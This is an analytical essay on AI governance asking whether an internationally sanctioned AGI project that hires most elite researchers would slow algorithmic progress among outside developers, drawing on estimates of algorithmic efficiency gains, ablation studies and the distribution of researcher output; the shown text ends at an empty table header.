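# Would hiring most top AI researchers into one project slow algorithmic progress elsewhere?

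## The argument and what it would have to show

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would have states set up a single, internationally approved organisation (the "sanctioned project") to build the most capable AI systems, and forbid anyone else from building them. "Outside developers" are everyone else who works on AI methods, lawfully or not: university groups, companies, the laboratories of states that haven't signed the agreement, and people working in secret.

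To enforce a ban of this kind, states need something they can measure, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling because researchers keep finding better methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes two ways this weakens a compute limit. On clusters that inspectors monitor, states have to lower the limit whenever it becomes possible to train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows. Elsewhere, it becomes possible to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

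So how long such a regime lasts depends on how fast outside developers improve their methods. One argument is that they would improve them slowly, because the sanctioned project would employ most of the best researchers. If so, hiring those researchers would help enforce the compute limit. But if a government relies on this argument and it is wrong, the limit could fail years earlier than planned.

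### Two designs for the project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the stricter design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work people do.) Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs and would control the trade in advanced chips. The consortium would attract top researchers with exclusive resources, money, reputation and interesting work. These researchers would undergo strict background checks, work in compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and accept non-compete clauses that kept them out of similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues expect algorithms to keep improving, so they would lower the compute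 threshold over time.

The looser design, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the design and includes a draft treaty. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The other founders would be its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain, with China invited to join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a threshold the project could change as algorithms became more efficient. The project would contract the work to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build a new laboratory, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger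 than would happen otherwise.

Neither proposal rests on the argument about researchers. Forethought argues that talent is a reason for the United States to join, because an international project could draw on other countries' researchers and could more easily recruit the best Americans, some of whom might refuse to work for a purely national one. The purpose of the monopoly is to make it possible to slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. Forethought published the proposal as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue, and its author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, according to a footnote in the forum version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*.

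MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI" would leave different people outside the project. Under "Intelsat for AGI", large companies could keep training models up to 10^27 FLOP without permission, so the outside developers would include rich firms acting legally. "Intelsat for AGI" would also involve less hiring than MAGIC. If one company won the contract, its staff would be in the project, and its rivals' staff would join only if they moved to that company.

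### What outside developers would be improving

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a simple example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4; the two performed about equally well, and GPT-5 took around five times less compute to train. (A month is not how long the fivefold saving took to find. The two companies had different methods, and each had been working on its own for years.)

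The same saving can go towards a better model. On an unchanged budget, a developer whose methods are five times more efficient can train a model that would once have needed five times the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "effective compute" for the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

The outside rate is the yearly factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the compute that outside developers need for a fixed capability. At a rate of 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today takes 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. Estimates for the whole field range from about 3 to 60 a year, but no one has measured the rate among outside developers after all the leading researchers have left to work elsewhere.

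### Six premises

The argument has six parts, and each is a matter of degree.

1. *Outside progress depends on skilled people.* It might depend more on experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on testing ideas, or on money for better training data. In that case moving people around changes little.

2. *Their contributions are very unequal.* There has to be a small group, the elite researchers, whose departure would reduce progress far more than their numbers suggest. Fame, citations and pay are imperfect signs of who they are. Barnett writes that few people can at present meaningfully advance the frontier, which is helpful to the argument without settling it: a field can be small and still have no stars.

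3. *The project can hire most of them and keep them.* Both designs assume that money, chips and interesting work will do it. Some researchers will dislike the secrecy, or the government behind the project, or will live in a country that did not join.

4. *Those who remain cannot make up the loss.* When a prominent scientist leaves, somebody else gets the post, the students and the computing budget. And if two groups were about to find the same idea, losing one of them costs very little.

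5. *Ideas found inside do not leak.* Economists call knowledge that one group produces and others use without paying for it a spillover. One participant in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* puts the difficulty neatly: algorithms diffuse to covert projects, and compute does not.

6. *AI systems cannot do the missing researchers' work.* If AI can automate AI research, Barnett notes, restrictions aimed at human researchers become far less effective. The same goes for hiring them.

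Outside developers' effective research labour is the total of their researchers, each weighted by contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that elite researchers supply 60% of this labour and the project hires three quarters of them. Outside developers would then lose 45% of their effective research labour. Progress need not fall by 45%, because it may respond weakly to labour. If AI agents replaced half of the missing labour, the labour loss would shrink to about 22%, and promotions among the remaining researchers would shrink it further.

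A weakness in one premise therefore usually makes the slowdown smaller without eliminating it. Leaks and automation are more serious, since either could cancel nearly all of the effect even if the hiring succeeded. Leaks could even speed up progress elsewhere, because a project with the best researchers and more compute than anyone has had before will presumably make more discoveries that could leak. Hausenloy and colleagues worry, for example, that their proposed consortium might learn to get existing capabilities out of smaller models, and that anyone who learned the technique could apply it to the largest models available. They would vet such work before sharing it, even with researchers in member states.

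### Hiring and the measures that would come with it

A sanctioned project would come with limits on compute and probably bans on some research, and the leading companies would probably stop publishing. Each of these could slow outside developers even if no researchers changed jobs, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole slowdown to hiring.

Limits on compute restrict experiments as well as training, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models that anyone can download, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. A cap set at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The estimates leave out failed experiments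 and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements were higher, but researchers under a cap would economise. Among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and separately restricts research. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. A state can also hire researchers without banning research elsewhere. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the project has a monopoly only on large training runs that aim at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic technologies,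 so companies outside it could still do cutting-edge research and profit from it. Under that version, nearly all of the slowdown would have to come from hiring.

If a research ban worked perfectly, on the other hand, hiring would add nothing to it, since the elite researchers would have had to stop anyway. Hiring matters where there is no ban or an imperfect one, because it gives lawful, well-paid work to the people best able to evade a ban and makes their whereabouts known. Barnett makes a similar point about surveillance, arguing that when so few people can advance the frontier, a government will find it hard to recruit the top ones into a secret programme unnoticed.

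Secrecy would cause the loss of published research, the effect that people most easily mistake for a result of hiring. Frontier companies still publish some useful methods, including ways to split a training run across distant clusters. If their staff moved into a secret project, the papers would stop and outside developers would lose access to such methods. But a project could hire everyone and still publish everything. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that is close to the reverse of MAGIC. Under Plan A, frontier research centres would publish their architectures and training methods while companies in several countries caught up with the leaders. The plan relies on an agreed ban on rapid, AI-driven research, and requires neither secrecy nor a monopoly on talent.

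The fair comparison, then, is between two worlds with the same compute limits and research bans, where the leading companies publish nothing. In one, the elite researchers work for the project, and in the other, they work outside it under the rules. The effect of hiring is the difference between these two worlds, which could well be smaller than the difference between either of them and the present. An excellent researcher who may use only eight chips and has no papers from the leading companies to read has already lost much of what made him or her productive. But a compute cap could also make hiring matter more. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, is more important when compute is scarce, and if elite researchers are the ones who have it, the cap makes them harder to replace.

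### Keeping a limit meaningful and keeping a lead

People want outside progress to be slow for two different reasons, and evidence that bears on one may be useless for the other.

One aim is to keep the compute limit meaningful. Because the dangerous capability is a fixed target, this depends on how fast outsiders improve their methods in absolute terms. The project's own speed matters only if its ideas leak. If the project improved its methods tenfold a year and outsiders improved theirs threefold, the project's lead would grow, but the limit would still erode threefold a year.

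The other aim is to keep the project ahead, which depends on relative speed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues, for the case of the United States and China, that a larger lead lets the leader afford a longer pause later. Hiring could widen the lead in two ways, since it takes researchers from one side and adds them to the other. But Forethought points out that a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that China might respond by merging its own efforts and speeding up. A safety-minded project may also stop on purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues want theirs to halt whenever it cannot show that its systems are safe. Even very slow outsiders would gain ground during a halt, although the compute limit might still hold. If outsiders' algorithms improved by a factor of 1.2 a year, they would need about 25 years to cut a compute requirement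 by a factor of 100.

### What a slowdown is worth

For the aim of keeping a limit meaningful, a short calculation turns a slowdown into years. Say that a dangerous capability currently requires G times as much compute as outside developers can put into one training run. Algorithmic progress divides the requirement by r, the outside rate, every year. After the elite researchers leave, progress runs at a fraction s of its former speed, so that the yearly factor becomes r to the power s. Meanwhile the compute available to outsiders grows by a factor c a year. After t years they have closed the gap by a factor of (r^s × c)^t, and they reach the capability when that equals G. Taking logarithms gives the time left:

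T = ln G / (s ln r + ln c)

Half speed means a year's progress takes two years. With r = 3, the yearly factor falls to the square root of 3, about 1.7.

Both terms in the denominator are needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats cheaper hardware and better algorithms as two separate reasons why a given capability takes less hardware over time, and hiring researchers affects only the algorithms. Barnett estimates that training performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. If an outside developer can still buy chips and its budget grows by 15% a year, its c is about 1.5. A regime that took chips away from outsiders, or kept lowering the amount they may use, would push c below 1.

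The table gives the years left for a shortfall of 100 and an outside rate of 3.

| Speed of outside progress (s) | Compute shrinks by 20% a year (c = 0.8) | Compute stays constant (c = 1) | Compute grows by half each year (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed (1) | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Nine tenths (0.9) | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Half (0.5) | 14.1 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Complete stop (0) | never | never | 11.4 |

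If compute stays constant, halving the speed of algorithmic progress outside the project doubles the time before outsiders arrive, from 4.2 years to 8.4. If compute grows by half each year, the same slowdown adds only about 21 months, from 3.1 years to 4.8. With that growth, outsiders would arrive after 11.4 years by buying chips even if algorithmic progress stopped completely. If compute shrinks, halving the speed of progress adds nearly nine years. Hiring researchers therefore complements chip controls but is a poor substitute for them.

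A project could recruit hundreds of famous people and still slow everyone else by only a tenth. This would add about six months with constant compute and three with growing compute (the row for nine tenths). To add years, hiring would have to cut outside progress by about half and keep it at that level. The formula treats s as constant, but in practice s might rise again as outsiders train successors or get better AI assistants.

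A faster outside rate also makes the gain smaller. If r = 10, Epoch AI's best guess for the whole field, and compute grows by half each year, halving the speed of algorithmic progress delays the date from 1.7 years away to 3.0. The shortfall G is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can say what a model will be able to do before training it. If G were 10 instead of 100, every finite figure in the table would be half as large.

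## What algorithmic progress consists of and who produced it

Algorithmic progress outside the project could come from very different kinds of work. If methods improve mainly because a handful of people have a large idea every few years, a project that hired those people might hold everyone else back for a long time. If instead thousands of researchers each contribute a saving of a few per cent, losing the best hundred matters less than how many competent people remain and how many experiments they can run.

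### The threefold estimate and its critics

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of a little under threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Much later work starts from this estimate. Ho and colleagues gathered test results for 231 language models, all scored on how well they predict standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They then took a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on, and added terms that make each parameter and each word of text more effective by a constant percentage each year. They fitted these yearly rates to the data.

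Later estimates mostly use benchmark scores, and several are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central figure of about sixfold a year. That figure depends on how much a model gains from extra compute alone, which the researchers took from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Using Llama 2 gives fourfold a year, and using Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, lists other estimates for Epoch AI, from threefold to a median of sixteenfold. Some of the newer ones include gains from post-training (training that comes after a model has learned to predict text), which the 2024 estimate left out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 2024 estimate, pooled with three others.

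All of these estimates infer progress from the models companies chose to build, which can bias the results, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 calculation by Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. In fact, some have better methods and know this when they decide how much data to use. If those laboratories use less data, the calculation will underestimate the effect of data and attribute the difference to the passage of time. Experiments that vary the data and hold methods fixed put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Whitfill writes that, on a first pass, the estimated growth rate could be about nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would reduce progress from threefold a year to roughly 12%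 a year.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since the laboratories with the best methods may also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 93% with the bias in one direction and 16.5% with it in the other. The gap between the exponents may have another cause, such as the size of the models in the dataset. But Ho has called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", and it applies to nearly every estimate drawn from existing models.

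### One large change, one correction and many small gains

Nobody can tell from statistics of this kind which inventions produced the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by experiment. They started with a very small Transformer, of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is the design behind almost all current language models, and it lets a model relate any word in a passage directly to any other. They then ran what researchers call an ablation experiment, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

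Most of the components improved efficiency only a little. Putting the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, before each layer instead of after it made training 1.87 times as efficient. AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training, was 1.67 times as efficient as the simplest such rule. Rotary position embeddings, which encode word order, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and SwiGLU, a new function inside each layer, by a factor of 1.17. Schedules for slowing learning towards the end of training differed in efficiency by less than 5%.

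The gains also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results would give 3.55. They compare reverting a component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which may then run worse than the original Model T because the other parts no longer fit. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time), gave a combined factor of 7.9 at this scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, brings the total to about 76. The 22,000 figure is still about 290 times larger.

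They looked for the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high error to 29-fold at a lower one, and extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives about 77-fold. But a modern Transformer and one with the older components improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the small changes since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

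The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text, but it favoured model size too heavily. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

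At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for about 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into sums, the Transformer makes up 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction most of the rest.

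These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and all the final runs took three days on eight chips. Varying the difference in slope between the two designs by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. An LSTM might also do better if researchers tuned it at large scale as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. The ranking is more robust than the totals, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout the tested range.

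If this is right, very few ideas produced most of the progress up to 2023. That helps the argument for hiring, because one group that finds the successor to the Transformer would contribute more than hundreds of people refining existing methods. It also makes the effect of hiring very hard to predict, because we can't tell from one invention of that size in eleven years what kind of person will make the next. A decade might also pass without another, whether or not the project hired anyone.

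### Why a small computing budget gains less

A method with a fixed saving cuts compute by the same proportion for everyone, so one that halves the compute Google needs also halves what a university group needs. With a scale-dependent innovation, the saving grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress made training perhaps 20 times more efficient for a developer using 10^16 FLOP, and thousands of times more efficient for one at the frontier. The smaller developer would have gained more from better chips, which the researchers estimate improved about 32-fold in ten years.

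So some measured progress comes from training with more compute rather than from new ideas. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute they were trained with, each using more than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Hiring researchers can't slow this kind of progress, but a limit on compute can.

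Economists usually write an AI system's capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, so doubling either one doubles C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer whose compute stays the same gains nothing from a new idea, even one from a top researcher.

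Outside developers would have far more compute than in that 10^16 example. The limits in the proposals above are 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, both well beyond the scale at which the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction improve efficiency, and outsiders could keep using both ideas. A cap would stop the gains from growing further. It might also keep outsiders from recognizing the next such method, which could look unremarkable at the scale where they can test it. The Kaplan rule illustrates the risk of relying on small-scale tests, because later researchers traced its error partly to the small models in the original experiments.

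Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for policy, using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the halving time since 2017 would have been about 13 months instead of 7, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from the Transformer. A fixed cap on training should therefore last longer than the threefold figure suggests, with less need to restrict research. If compute keeps growing, big ideas become easier to notice. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, a badly built one in 2026 might still beat an LSTM a hundredfold, and a researcher would need little taste to see it. Hiring the people with the best taste is less useful in both cases, because a strict cap leaves less progress to slow, and without a cap ordinary researchers are more likely to find the big ideas themselves.

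There may also be more than two scale-dependent methods. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one with a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other with a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produced recent reasoning models, seems to work poorly on small models, though nobody has cleanly measured how its effectiveness varies with model size.

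### Data, engineering and new abilities

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the progress since 2018 into five kinds, while admitting to no experience of training language models:

- Improvements to the core learning method, beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes guesses that these add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let a model handle long texts, which seem very important but are hard to express as a saving.
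- Engineering for particular chips and clusters. This takes constant work, but it has a ceiling, since no one can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better training data.
- Changes that give models new abilities, such as training on human feedback and long reasoning before an answer.

The third item employs many skilled people, but their work barely shows in the statistics. A reader of the essay collected figures for the share of the chips' theoretical speed that large training runs achieved. It was 30% on a single chip in 2019, and between 38% and 55% on thousands of chips in several runs since 2022. Engineers had to work hard to keep that share from falling as clusters grew. An outside developer with a small, fixed cluster would need less of that work, so losing the people who do it would matter less.

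Byrnes raised the estimate for the first item from threefold to fivefold after readers objected. One reader's comment, drafted largely by an AI model, listed over a dozen methods that Gundlach's team had not tested, all from the published recipes of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. A member of the team replied that those methods came after the period they were studying. Still, the list suggests that many contributors have kept making small improvements.

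At the guessed rate of 30% a year, outside developers with constant compute would need more than 17 years to close a 100-fold shortfall, instead of the 4.2 years calculated in the previous section. Better data would shorten the wait considerably.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.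 The newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, outsiders would need about ten years to close the same shortfall.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, because much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable, and that benefit doesn't show up as a compute saving at 10^19 FLOP. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to store almost anything useful. Better data also can't account for the 22,000-fold figure, because Ho and colleagues scored models on predicting fixed texts, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps little with that.

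Data work seems to depend less on a few exceptional people than inventing new architectures does. Much of it consists of training on a candidate dataset, measuring the result and trying again. But it does depend on money. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over a billion dollars. Developers outside the project could keep using the public collections, but few would have budgets that large, regardless of which researchers they employed. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are also selected from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed archive can't keep producing gains forever.

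### What it takes to match a fixed score

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separate what all developers share from what each company has to itself. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression explains each score by the model's compute, its release period, the company that made it, and a remainder particular to the model. Dividing the effect of a period or company by the effect of compute converts it to a compute multiplier.

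At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Shared algorithmic progress over the same time was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Compute figures for the closed models are outside estimates, but the pattern holds without them.

The 80 to 90% measures what made the best model better than its predecessors. It doesn't show that researchers hardly matter, or that hiring them would achieve nothing, because how long a compute limit lasts depends on how little compute outsiders need for a fixed capability. Mertens and colleagues examined this by looking at the smallest model to reach a modest score, 15% after allowing for guessing. Among the large developers, the compute this took fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.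 With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

A 50-fold fall in about two years is roughly sevenfold a year, far faster than the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han found by varying recipes and public data. One likely reason is that developers use stronger models to build weaker ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training it on that model's outputs, and the compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer without access to a stronger model would make slower progress. Reducing the compute needed may also be easier for modest scores than for the abilities a treaty would be meant to limit.

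Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold saving. Shared progress was less steady than a yearly rate implies. In the main regression, the whole 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, with no further increase in the last period. Among the ten major developers, the shared gain is too small to distinguish from zero.

Companies' estimated efficiency doesn't match their reputations. Relative to small developers, Microsoft got about 61 times as much from its compute and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The published coefficients imply factors of about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but the errors are wide enough that neither may have had any advantage. Microsoft's lead probably comes more from its Phi models, small models trained heavily on synthetic text, than from better staff. Within a single company, after allowing for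 release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, even though the same employer, often with the same people, produced both. Some of that spread comes from specialised models and noise in the data, but it is a reason to doubt that a company's efficiency depends mainly on who works there.

### Where eleven widely used methods came from

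The published recipes for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, share many of the same methods, most of which have known inventors. The table lists the origins of eleven of these methods, along with the savings in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues report for the ones they covered.

| Method | Purpose | Inventors and year | Where they worked | Saving in compute |
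|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (modern sparse form) | Use only part of the network for each word | Shazeer and six others, 2017 | Google | About 2, from other studies |
| Transformer | Relate all the words in a passage directly | Vaswani, Shazeer and six others, 2017 | Google | About 77 over LSTMs at 2017 budgets |
| AdamW | Adjust parameters during training | Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017 | University of Freiburg | Negligible over its predecessor, Adam |
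| RMSNorm | Keep values inside the network in range | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | 1.09 over the older method |
| SwiGLU | Improve the function inside each layer | Shazeer, 2020 | Google | 1.17 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Represent word order | Su and colleagues, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | 1.44 |
| FlashAttention | Move less data within the chip | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | None; it saves time instead |
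| DPO | Train on human preferences without a separate reward model | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Stanford | Not tested |
| GRPO | Do reinforcement learning without a second "critic" model | Shao and colleagues, 2024 | DeepSeek, with two Beijing universities | Not tested |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | Shrink the memory a model needs for long texts | DeepSeek-V2 team, 2024 | DeepSeek | Not tested |
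| Muon | Adjust parameters during training | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | An informal group; published as a blog post | Not tested |

Noam Shazeer is credited on all three Google entries in the table and wrote the SwiGLU paper alone. Shazeer was also the sole author of the 2019 paper on multi-query attention, the first in the line of memory-saving methods that Byrnes traces to DeepSeek's MLA. One person would be unlikely to appear this often if only luck and employer mattered. The concentration is even greater when methods are weighted by their savings, because the Transformer saved more than everything else in the table combined.

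By count, though, eight of the eleven came from outside Google, four of them from universities. Rotary embeddings came from a company that few AI researchers outside China had heard of, and Jianlin Su first described them on a personal blog. Muon became known through a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Its main author, Keller Jordan, later joined OpenAI, and Su joined Moonshot. Both researchers became well known because of these inventions, so a project that had recruited by reputation a year earlier would probably have missed them.

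The Transformer is weaker evidence for lone genius than its effect suggests. Its eight authors said they contributed equally and were listed in random order. Its central attention mechanism came from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio in 2014, in work associated with the University of Montreal, and mixture of experts dates back to 1991. Shazeer also had Google's chips and colleagues, which most people of similar ability lacked.

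The table is seriously biased because it can include only published work. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in it at all, although both have been at the frontier for years. Since about 2023 the leading companies have said little about how they train their best models, so the more recent entries come from universities, Chinese companies and amateurs. The company-specific half of the 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues found suggests that the missing part is large. We can't tell from the published record whether a few people or hundreds produced most of it. We also can't tell from a list of inventors how long the field would have waited for each method if its inventor had been working somewhere else.

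## How much more the best researchers contribute

If every AI researcher contributed equally, a project that hired one in a hundred of them would take 1% of research labour away from everyone else. Shazeer's name is on three of the eleven methods above, which suggests that contributions are very unequal. How much a project could take by hiring a hundred people depends on how unequal contributions are and whether it could pick the hundred who would contribute most.

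### Four meanings of "top researcher"

A top researcher can be someone who is highly cited, highly paid, senior enough to run a large team, or impossible to replace. The argument that hiring top researchers would slow progress elsewhere depends on their being the last kind. Citations and job titles are public, and newspapers report pay, but there's no list of who is hard to replace.

Highly cited researchers and those whom companies hire do overlap. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years into their careers with average citations. But citations also go to whoever published first, even if a rival was a month behind and the field would have lost almost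 nothing without the first paper. Researchers who join a secretive company stop earning citations for new work. A research director may not have run an experiment in years, while an engineer who can keep a training run on 10,000 chips from crashing may have no public record.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that companies look for the most coveted researchers to have good judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. Outside developers would miss the judgement most. If a compute limit prevented them from running enormous experiments, they would have less use for that experience.

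That experience is scarce partly because few people have had the chips to acquire it. In Wallstreetcn's report on the Chinese market for AI researchers, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). When ByteDance began systematically recruiting core researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names. Some people missing from such lists could presumably do the job if they had a cluster to learn on.

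### Why output is so unequal

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. About 60% of authors had only one paper. Later researchers found similar patterns in many fields, and the rule is now called Lotka's law.

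In 1957, William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, suggested why some researchers produce far more than others. Publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it well, recognising a result and writing it up, and their effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight steps will produce about 25 times as much. When many independent factors multiply, output is roughly lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The same could apply to AI research, where engineering, inventing algorithms and coordinating thousands of chips are separate skills.

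Early success also leads to more success, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. A researcher with an early hit gets more students, more computing power and more invitations to collaborate. To the extent that the researcher's later output comes from these advantages, a successor in the same position would produce much of it.

Paper counts are a poor measure of contribution. The Transformer paper counts the same as a minor follow-up, and the head of a large laboratory may be listed as an author on dozens of papers a year without having read all of them.

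Weighting papers by citations helps with the first problem but doesn't settle how to divide credit among co-authors. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which larger teams consistently had more impact, and another which found that the most cited scientists' best-known papers tend to have many authors. They conclude that the idea of the lone genius is increasingly inaccurate. They may be right, but the studies don't show that team members are interchangeable, because strong researchers attract large teams and a project with fifty authors can still depend on one of them.

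### Hiring one hundred out of ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI methods and the project hires the 100 who contribute most. The table compares four ways contributions might vary. In a lognormal distribution, sigma measures the spread. With a sigma of 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median contributes 2.7 times as much as the median researcher. With a sigma of 1.5, the multiple is 4.5. In the 80/20 Pareto distribution, the top fifth of researchers account for 80% of all contributions, the top fifth of that group account for 80% of that 80%, and so on.

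| How contributions vary | Share of the top 100 | Share of the top 1,000 | Departures that would remove half of all contributions | Best researcher relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
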